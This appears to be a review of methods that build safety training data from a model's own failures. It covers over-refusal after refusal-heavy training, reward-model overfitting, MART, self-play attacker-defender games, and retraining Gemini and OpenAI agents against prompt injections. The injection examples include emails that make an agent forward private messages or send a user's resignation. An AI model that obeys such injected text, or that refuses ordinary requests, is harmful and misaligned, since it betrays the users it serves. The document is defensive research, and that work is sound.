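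*Safety for Whom?* shows that training on a complete set of harmful prompts without harmless ones can make a model refuse far too often. The researchers had the target model, Qwen3-8B, write refusals to requests for political manipulation, and a classifier checked them. After one attempt, 19.88% of the prompts had no acceptable refusal. Discarding those prompts could have removed the hardest examples, so the researchers retried them with progressively stronger instructions to refuse, which reduced the share to 0.20%. Training on the completed set raised the model's refusal rate on political manipulation from 9.47% to 84.75%, but also raised its over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. The ordinary instructions used with Data Advisor may have prevented such extreme over-refusal.

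Other methods generate data from the model's failures. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a second model, the proposer, to write prompts that a target model handles badly. The proposer writes a batch, the target responds, and a judge identifies the failures. DPO then trains the proposer to write more prompts like those that caused failures. After several cycles, the target trains on the proposer's prompts, paired with better responses. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the proposer found over 18 times as many prompts that drew unsafe responses as earlier methods had. Anthropic's A3 also uses the target model's failures to form hypotheses about what is going wrong.

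### Later generators

Several newer methods also generate data to fill gaps in coverage, but few test the target model. One approach starts from a fixed list of risks, which prevents the drift into odd categories. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes safety training data for AI agents that combines 15 sources of risk, 21 ways to fail and 11 kinds of real-world harm. Its developers label every example on all three dimensions, so they can see which combinations are rare and stop common ones from dominating. This provides the missing counts, but the balance depends on the labels rather than on what a target model gets wrong.

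In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) began with 14 categories of harm and had a model invent people who might make harmful requests, then other people connected to them. From a hacker, for instance, the model went on to invent a reclusive developer who builds phishing tools. They sorted the resulting prompts into 100 kinds of harmful intent and measured how evenly the prompts were spread across them. The prompts scored 6.21, compared with 5.56 for the best of six older data sets and 6.64 for a perfectly even spread.

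TRIDENT has two versions, and only the Edge version uses feedback from a model. For that version, Wu and colleagues rewrote each prompt with six jailbreak methods and picked one rewrite at random. The rewrite replaced the original prompt if it got past Llama-3.1-8B, the model they later fine-tuned. This check happens before training, so it can't adapt as the model's weaknesses change.

Broad coverage of harm again came with more refusals of harmless requests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* reports that a Llama 3.1 model trained on the other version, TRIDENT-Core, gave unsafe responses to about 2.5% of harmful prompts on average, but refused about 51% of harmless ones. Training on a set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmless, gave an unsafe response rate of 4.4% and a refusal rate of 28%. A generator made the harmless half using feedback from a guard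 model rather than the target model. It rewrote prompts until the guard model flagged them, while a judge checked that they were still harmless.

Another group of methods looks for gaps in the concepts that the data activates inside a model. These methods use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that splits a model's hidden states into many features, some of which respond to a recognisable concept such as burglary. Li, Wu and colleagues compared the features activated by a small seed set with those activated by a large collection on the same subject. They generated examples for the missing features and kept an example only if it activated the intended one. In their toxicity-detection task, the share of relevant features covered correlated with performance at 0.95. Covering more features helped even when the number of generated examples stayed at 200.

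This measure can also mislead. In the experiments behind the 2,400-example set, choosing the prompts that added the most new features favoured long ones. That rule left 5.82% of responses unsafe on HarmEval, a test of harmful questions, compared with 1.73% for random selection. Dividing each prompt's number of new features by its length in words reduced the figure to 0.55%.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies feature coverage to safety training. Its researchers identified safety-related features of Qwen3-8B that a sample of WildJailbreak didn't activate, and generated harmful and harmless examples for them. The generated examples covered 99.74% of the target features. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on different mixtures and tested it on WildJailbreak's evaluation set:

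| Safety examples added to 50,000 general ones | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% |
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak and 4,000 generated without targeting features | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak and 4,000 generated for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0% | 21.5% |

Compared with untargeted generation, targeting the features reduced over-refusal by 15.5 points but raised the attack success rate by 4 points. *Qwen-Scope* reports this as a rise in safety accuracy from 72.00% to 77.75%, a measure that weights refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones equally. The method reads the target model's internal features but doesn't check the model's responses before choosing what to generate.

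*MOSAIC* (2026) does use the target model's failures. It tests the model for safety, over-refusal and instruction following, and an AI agent uses the results to choose the next data mixture within a fixed token budget. If a round of training makes the model refuse too much, the next mixture can correct for it. The loop changes the proportions and focus of existing data sets but doesn't invent new topics.

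*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method for improving general abilities rather than safety. The method builds a profile of a model's weak skills from its failures and generates new instructions to target them. It does this because, according to the paper, a model generating data without constraints tends to produce too many examples of skills it already has.

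## Training on attacks found against the current model: MART and self-play

Data Advisor doesn't test the target model, so it can't identify the requests the model handles badly. The methods in this section find these requests by attacking the model during training. They train an attacker to write prompts that draw unsafe answers, then use the results to improve both the attacker and the target. As the target learns to resist old attacks, the attacker has to find new ones, so the training data should follow the target's current weaknesses. How well this works depends largely on whether the attacker keeps finding new attacks.

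### How MART sorts its data

Ge and colleagues built MART at Meta in 2023. The attacker and the target both began as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on just under 4,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers also collected about 2,400 handwritten adversarial prompts, each with a category of harm and a style of attack, and set aside about 750 of them as a test called SafeEval. They first trained the attacker to take one handwritten prompt and produce another from the same category and in the same style.

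Each round then has five steps:

1. The attacker receives prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers the new prompts.
3. Two reward models, which are judges that output a numerical score, rate each answer for safety and for helpfulness.
4. If the safety score is low, the attack worked, and the prompt joins the attacker's training set.
5. If both scores are high, the prompt and the answer join the target's training set.

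Both models train on their new sets with SFT, and the next round begins. The best cut-offs for the target's data were 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness. Answers that are safe but unhelpful go into neither set.

The target therefore learns only from prompts it has already answered well at least once. A prompt that draws an unsafe answer trains the attacker, and it helps the target only if the attacker then writes similar prompts and the target answers some of those well. Zhang and colleagues instead paired prompts their model had failed on directly with a refusal, and found these prompts more useful than ones the model already refused.

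Ge and colleagues found two ways to get good answers to harder prompts. In the first round, they put a safety instruction before each prompt, which produced more answers worth keeping. They dropped the instruction after that round because it made the improved model overcautious. In the last round, they generated several answers to each prompt, so only one had to be good.

### What four rounds achieved

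The table shows the violation rate, the percentage of answers that the safety reward model scored below 0.5. Anthropic Harmless is a public set of adversarial prompts that were not used in training.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New attacks from the attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

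The attacker kept pace with the target in the second round, then fell behind. Training the attacker was still worthwhile. When Ge and colleagues instead prompted a fixed model with sample attacks, it found the fewest weaknesses and barely improved the target's safety. They also tried GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of text to append to a harmful request. It was the most successful attack in the first round, but one round of fine-tuning made it less effective, and training on its odd-looking strings did little to improve safety on ordinary prompts.

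The safety scores in the table come from the same reward model that was used to select the training data. Violations on SafeEval fell by 84.7% according to the reward model, but by only 53.7%, from 17.2% to 8.0%, according to human raters. The reward model's violation rate was higher than the humans' for the original model and lower for the trained one, as we would expect if the target had partly overfit to the reward model. But the reward model also gave ChatGPT a lower violation rate than the humans did (2.9% against 5.7%), and ChatGPT was not trained on its scores. Overfitting therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

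Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the researchers' own questions and hardly changed on AlpacaEval. Both tests consist of ordinary requests, so they would miss most over-refusal.

### Why MART stopped

By the fourth round, only one new attack in ten worked. The loop trained on successful attacks, and too few remained for a fifth round. Ge and colleagues suggest that further progress would need attacks from other algorithms or from people.

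A falling success rate can mean that the target has become hard to fool, or that the attacker keeps using attacks the target has already learned to resist. MART's attacker learns to write prompts like those that worked before, so its training does little to move it beyond the categories and styles of its handwritten seeds. Human raters still judged 8% of the answers on SafeEval unsafe, so the target had weaknesses left. Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers also found their task harder each round, but their scores rose again once they could place messages inside a conversation.

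### Self-play as a game

Later methods replace MART's large rounds with reinforcement learning, which generates new attacks for each training step. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

The model first acts as the attacker. It receives a plain prompt from WildJailbreak, reasons privately and rewrites the prompt. The same model then acts as the defender. It sees only the rewritten prompt, reasons privately and answers. The WildGuard classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. These labels determine the attacker's and defender's rewards, and RL updates the weights they share.

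Half of the 26,000 starting prompts are harmless, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses one of them. If all the prompts were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything. A further reward encourages the attacker to preserve each prompt's original intent, so that the defender continues to see both harmful and harmless prompts.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use nearly the same rewards and publish the amounts. An answer earns or loses 1 point for safety and half a point for refusing or complying correctly:

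| Request | Defender's response | Safety | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Gives a safe answer without refusing | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Answers safely | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The attacker receives the negative of the total, plus half a point if it follows the required format or minus half a point if it doesn't. In group-based RL, only the reward differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Refusing a harmless request is therefore penalized even though its total is positive, because it scores one point lower than answering. Helping with a harmful request scores three points lower than refusing.

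The second row is less appealing. A reply that declines to help someone dodge taxes but describes legal ways to pay less may lose a point if the judge doesn't count it as a refusal. MART deliberately kept such replies.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Let r(a, d) be the judge's score for response d to attack a. In Liu and colleagues' simplified game, r is −1 for an unsafe response and zero or more for a safe one. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

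$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\;d\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,d)\big]$$

Here π_A and π_D are the two sides' strategies, the probabilities with which each side produces its possible outputs. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. If one prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time and push the average score down to −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the average at equilibrium would also be −1. But the defender could then raise the average to at least zero by refusing everything, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

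Wen and colleagues object that this theorem concerns a prompt's average score, so a defender that responds at random could still occasionally give an unsafe response. They instead use the stricter subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, even one the attacker never sends. If a refusal always scores at least zero, every response such a defender might give is safe. This result is stronger, but it follows mostly from the definition, which already requires the best possible response to every prompt.

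In both theorems, "safe" means safe according to the judge. If the judge fails to recognise some kind of harmful advice, a defender at equilibrium may give that advice freely.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra rewards restrict the attacker, and that their theorem's guarantee covers only attacks within those restrictions. In practice, the coverage is even narrower because the defender trains on the prompts the attacker actually writes. An attacker that only rewrites single messages gives it no training on long conversations.

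Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues present theirs as a description of where the process would end, and a model with billions of parameters may never get there.

### How much Self-RedTeam improved safety

Liu and colleagues trained four ordinary chat models and one whose refusals had been removed. For Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 21.7% to 10.6% on DAN. The model still answered 96.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts, compared with 99.2% before training.

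Comparing self-play with RL on a fixed set of prompts is a better measure of what self-play adds. Each cell below gives two attack success rates in per cent, the first for fixed prompts and the second for self-play. Both versions also trained on ordinary instructions.

| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 32.8 / 33.0 | 19.3 / 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 21.4 / 22.2 | 15.9 / 16.1 |
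| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 10.4 / 10.6 | 8.4 / 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 | 13.7 / 14.4 |

Self-play clearly helped on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting prompts. It made little difference on the other two tests, and on one of them, DAN, it was very slightly worse for all four models. The comparison may overstate the benefit, because the fixed set appears to have consisted of plain prompts, and a set with good jailbreaks would have been a stronger baseline.

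The ordinary instructions were important for general quality. Self-play without them cut Qwen2.5-14B's AlpacaEval score from 36.9 to 21.0, while self-play that included them raised it to 38.1.

Private reasoning reduced over-refusal, at least for Llama. Llama-3.1-8B trained by self-play without reasoning answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts. Adding reasoning raised this to 85.2%, and adding ordinary instructions as well raised it to 93.6%.

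Liu and colleagues also used other judges to check that the models had not merely learned to score well with WildGuard. In one test, PAIR repeatedly rewrote each attack based on the model's replies, and a different classifier scored the results. The attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on using WildGuard as the judge.

### MAGIC's separate attacker

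When one model plays both roles, each update has to make the same weights better at both attack and defence. Wen and colleagues argue that these aims conflict, so MAGIC uses a separate model for each role and trains one at a time, switching every 15 steps.

An ordinary chat model makes a poor attacker because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. Wen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies before the game began. During RL, the attacker started to combine strategies, for example using both role-play and translation in the same request. They caution that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on this early training and on model size.

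MAGIC, which ReSI later used as a baseline, lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. This comparison favored MAGIC because the judge, Qwen3Guard, had also supplied MAGIC's rewards. With GPT-4o as the judge and PAIR as the attack, the gap was smaller, with success rates of 25.3% for MAGIC and 31.9% for Self-RedTeam.

The most informative results come from versions of MAGIC with parts removed:

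| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| RL without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without early training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Full MAGIC resisted WildJailbreak's attacks less well than any of the reduced versions, but it was better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones that looked similar. The version without an attacker, for instance, answered nearly all of XSTest's plain questions but refused half of the harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style. The main benefit of an adapting attacker in this experiment was less over-refusal, which is valuable but not what one would guess from the theory.

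### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge is a weakness in any of these loops, because the attacker and defender have many chances to discover its mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge too. The attacker, defender and judge all start from the same Qwen3 model, and training alternates among them. The only seed material is 200 harmful requests, combined with nine ways of disguising them.

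The evaluator sorts each answer into one of three classes, which determine the defender's reward:

$$R_D=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{unsafe}\\ 0 & \text{plain refusal}\\ 1 & \text{safe and helpful}\end{cases}$$

This scheme favours a safe alternative over a bare refusal, unlike MAGIC's rewards. The attacker earns points for getting unsafe answers from several models at once and for preserving the meaning of the original request. It loses points if an attack resembles its earlier successes in wording or meaning.

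The evaluator learns from the attacks and answers that the other two models produce. A panel of separate models votes on whether each answer is safe, and further models judge whether it is useful. These outside judgments keep the evaluator from simply changing in step with the other two models.

For the 14-billion-parameter version, the attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8% to 67.8%. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the defender dropped from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, two public sets of harmful requests. Scores in mathematics, coding and science barely changed. The reported tests don't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the effect of the three-way reward on over-refusal is unclear.

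Training the evaluators is a sensible precaution, but it evidently doesn't make a weak evaluator reliable. On 3,000 labelled answers, the largest evaluator's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%, while the 8-billion-parameter version improved from 54.9% to 64.3% and the 4-billion-parameter version from 48.2% to 56.2%. After training, the smallest evaluator was still wrong on more than four answers in ten, and its verdicts served as the defender's reward. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify such errors over successive rounds.

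### Why generated attacks become alike

An attacker trained with RL tends to repeat the same kind of attack. Suppose it writes 16 attacks and the three that succeed all use a fictional frame. Training makes fictional frames more likely, so they account for more of the next batch and more of its successes. A different kind of attack that worked equally well would earn no extra reward for its novelty.

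An adapting defender should interrupt this cycle by learning to resist the repeated tactic. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic appeared in more than 30%.

Training against an adapting defender kept attacks more diverse at first, but this advantage mostly disappeared with more training. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another against a defender that kept learning. The paper measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request, relative to the untrained attacker. After 12 updates to the attacker, diversity had fallen to 0.50 with the fixed defender and 0.89 with the adapting one. After 24 updates, it was 0.52 with the fixed defender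 and 0.55 with the adapting one. By then, a single four-word opening began more than 80% of the attacks in both runs.

Tava attributes the narrowing to a reward that counts only success. From the start, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often. Each condition had only one run. The defender's updates were also small, so a defender that learns faster might do better. But *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also found that training both sides with group-based RL tends to reduce diversity, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem.

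Tan and colleagues tested TriPlay-RL without its diversity penalty, without its adapting opponents, and without either. The last two columns show the attacker's success rate against a weak model and a more resistant one.

| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting opponents and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Adapting opponents only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
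| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker that had neither adapting opponents nor the penalty wrote almost the same attack every time. It almost always succeeded against the weak model but almost never against the resistant one. Adapting opponents increased the diversity of attacks far more than the penalty did.

Narrowing can also make a defender look safer than it is. Wen and colleagues saw MAGIC's attacker struggle more as training went on, and interpreted this as the game settling into an equilibrium. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, later tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. The attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time after 150 training steps but only 14.3% after 300, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. MAGIC's own settings call for stopping at step 200, which may have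 avoided the worst of this decline.

### Rewarding variety and replaying old attacks

If the attacker switches to new attacks, the defender may lose its resistance to the old ones (catastrophic forgetting). DACE keeps an archive of successful attacks to address both problems.

Yu and colleagues divide attacks into 12 categories of harm and 10 styles, which gives a grid of 120 cells. The attacker states which cell each attack belongs to and earns a bonus for filling sparse cells:

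$$R_{\text{div}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(p_{\text{new}})-H(p)}{\max_b\,[H(p_b)-H(p)]}\right)$$

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the archive covers the grid. The numerator is the gain in evenness from adding the new attack to the current distribution p. The denominator is the largest gain any single attack could bring, where p_b is the distribution after adding one attack to cell b. An attack in the emptiest cell gets a bonus of almost exactly 1, and one in a crowded cell gets little or nothing. Without the denominator, the bonus would shrink as the archive grew, because one more attack hardly changes a large archive. Failed attacks get half the bonus.

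The defender trains on a mixture of new attacks and old ones from the archive. For each old attack, DACE counts successes s and failures f against the changing defender and estimates its current threat:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

An attack that has succeeded once and never failed scores 2/3, and three later failures would lower this to 1/3. The counts shrink by 10% each round, so old evidence loses influence. DACE mostly replays attacks with high scores, but some randomness in the selection makes it occasionally recheck those with few trials, so one lucky refusal doesn't remove a dangerous attack from the archive.

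This kept the attacker effective. After 300 steps, it succeeded 67.7% of the time against the four unfamiliar models, compared with 14.3% for MAGIC's attacker. Its late attacks covered 88% of the combinations in the grid, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. Their entropy was only slightly higher (3.46 against 3.38, with a maximum of 4.79) because the attacker still relied heavily on some combinations. The defender also continued to resist attacks from earlier rounds, which succeeded less than 2% of the time.

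DACE's benefit for the defender varied between models. Compared with MAGIC, it lowered ASR on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 7.6% to 7.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered ASR from 14.7% to 11.8%, but also lowered the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered from 93.2% to 89.4%.

Another remedy is to train the attacker against several defenders, since an attack that works on one may fail on another. TriPlay-RL does this. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes self-play at a much larger scale, also reports more diverse attacks with several defenders than with one.

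None of these remedies widens the range of attacks the attacker can express. All of DACE's training attacks are single messages, so Yu and colleagues tested its defender with X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. They tried ten attack plans for each of 158 requests and counted a request as a failure if any plan worked. The original Qwen2.5-7B failed on 94.9% of the requests, compared with 89.9% after training with Self-RedTeam, 85.4% with MAGIC and 79.1% with DACE. Individual plans worked 37.5% of the time against DACE's defender, down from 50.7%. Training on single messages therefore gave some protection against multi-turn attacks, but an attacker with ten plans could still get a harmful answer to most requests.

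## Retraining deployed agents against newly found prompt injections

In the attacks described so far, the attacker types the request. When an AI agent reads web pages, emails and files for its user, the people who wrote that material can also attack the agent by hiding instructions in what they write, hoping that the agent follows them instead of the user's. This is called a prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Google's Gemini to summarise unread emails. If one email contains a successful injection, Gemini forwards the user's private messages to the attacker.

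This is an indirect injection. In a direct one, the person chatting with the model tries to override the developer's instructions.

Ordinary refusal training offers little protection against indirect injections, because the injected request can be one a user might reasonably make, such as forwarding an email. The model has to recognise that the request came from someone else. It should then usually ignore the injection and finish the summary or other task the user asked for, rather than refuse.

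### Why injections suit adaptive curation

Attackers change their methods when a defence stops them, so a fixed set of training attacks goes out of date. General progress in AI doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini models were sometimes easier to attack when they were better at following instructions.

Success is also unusually easy to check. Let y be the model's output and d a piece of private information, such as a passport number. Shi and colleagues score each attempt as follows:

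$$A(y,d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains a working call that sends } d \text{ to the attacker}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A program can check the recipient and the contents of the message. The loop therefore doesn't depend on a judge model's opinion, unlike MART's.

The attacker doesn't know d in advance, so Shi and colleagues measure an injection by the share of unseen conversations in which it works. An injection that works in most of them is especially dangerous because an attacker can send it to many people. Creating a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences cost less than $10.

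### Fine-tuning Gemini on successful attacks

Google DeepMind prepared training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. The researchers generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email and had access to invented private information.
2. They ran three automated attack methods to find injections that worked, then used the results to generate many thousands more.
3. They produced a safe response to each successful attack. To do this, they added a warning about private information to the prompt and kept the responses in which the attack then failed. A classifier that saw only the user's request and the response removed any remaining responses that seemed to follow the injection.

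Fine-tuning then taught the model to give the safe response. Ge and colleagues had used a similar method in MART's first round. This method keeps the training responses close to what the model would normally write, which reduces the risk of damaging its other abilities. The researchers also used reinforcement learning.

They first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were not in the new training data. The attack success rate was 92% for Gemini 2.0 and 18% for Gemini 2.5.

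Then they ran the three attack methods again, this time directly against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each method found. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
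| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from about 89% to 42%, and some of the protection carried over to the calendar tool. But TAP still found an injection that almost always worked there, and it needed only 2,160 queries to the model, compared with 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that testing with only the old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was. Part of the difference arises because the 18% covers many injections while the table reports only the best ones, but an attacker can also choose the best one.

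The comparison can't show exactly how much the new data helped, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly offset the training's benefit against attacks written in ordinary language. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the attack data would have isolated the data's effect. The tests also used the same attack methods as the training, so they don't measure protection against new methods.

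The training doesn't seem to have made Gemini less useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, although the leaderboard might not reveal a reluctance to use tools.

In the hardest test, a simple warning in the prompt did more than the training. Adding it to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already reduced the rate to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0. It can't fully replace training, because it instructs the model not to reveal private information, which users sometimes want an agent to share. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works less well against multi-step attacks.

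### Responding quickly in Atlas

Google's account describes preparing data for a new model, while OpenAI has described a loop for an agent already in use. The agent is part of OpenAI's Atlas web browser and can click and type on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that OpenAI used RL to train an automated attacker. The attacker tries each injection on a simulated agent, sees the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before submitting it.

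When the attacker finds a new class of successful injection, OpenAI trains an updated agent and prioritizes attacks that the current agent fails to resist. After finding one such class, it released a retrained model to all Atlas users in December 2025. In OpenAI's demonstration of one attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

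Adapting the data makes sense here because speed matters. If OpenAI finds an attack and retrains the agent before criminals discover it, the attack may never harm anyone. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. The company can also add techniques from real attacks to the loop.

Besides retraining the agent, OpenAI responds to new attacks by improving its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and the safeguards around the model. Its account gives neither the attack success rates before and after the update nor the time a fix takes, so readers can't tell how much the retraining helped or whether the loop is fast enough.

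### GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI provided much more evidence in July 2026, when it described GPT-Red, an attack model for internal use. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 through the kind of attacker-defender game described in the previous section. *GPT-Red* reports that this training used about as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent production model, which made it the largest safety training run that any developer had documented.

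The researchers turned ordinary agent tasks into attack scenarios by letting GPT-Red edit one tool result or a few files. Attacks that broke the scenario's rules earned no reward. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and for completing the original task, so they couldn't do well by just stopping work.

GPT-Red found successful attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series through GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for the RL training of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 had not been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its weaknesses are not evidence that this training failed.

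However, GPT-5.5 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors. OpenAI began training on such attacks with GPT-5.2, according to the *GPT-Red* paper, or with GPT-5.3, according to the *GPT-Red* announcement. Training against weaker attackers evidently didn't protect GPT-5.5 from a stronger one. The same could happen to GPT-5.6 when an attacker stronger than GPT-Red appears.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that adapting the attacker helps. OpenAI trained a small GPT-5 model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned during training. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust final model on direct injections that OpenAI had kept out of training.

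GPT-Red is also a capable attacker outside its training scenarios. OpenAI recreated a public 2025 competition in which people tried to attack agents, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. Anthropic goes further in describing its browser defences, saying that human experts consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

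### Known attacks, fresh attacks and new kinds

Training works best on attacks that the developers already know. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. People wrote those attacks for older models, so this result doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against people who could study it and adapt their attacks.

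OpenAI also tested whether the protection extends to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one data set from each area, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding from the attack training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. The protection generalised substantially, but many of the strongest attacks still worked.

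New attacks succeeded much less often on average. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios and could test and revise its injections, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. This is a harder test than replaying old attacks. It would have been even harder if OpenAI had first trained GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, because an attacker can learn a particular model's weaknesses.

The results also depend on where the injection appears. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of its indirect ones. Two sister models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks.

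OpenAI continued this training for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

These averages can make an agent sound safer than it is, because an attacker may get many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

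$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If injection attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 98% chance of at least one success at a success rate of 3.77%, and a 19% chance at 0.21%. Real attempts aren't independent, and successes probably cluster in certain tasks, so some tasks may be much safer than these figures imply and others much more dangerous.

Evidence about new kinds of attack is thinner. The most relevant results for GPT-6 Astra come from tests with jailbreaks rather than injections. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and Astra refused most of the attacks in the set. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns and differed considerably from those used in training. OpenAI considers this promising evidence of generalisation. It probably is, but OpenAI developed all these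 attackers, and outsiders may devise quite different attacks.

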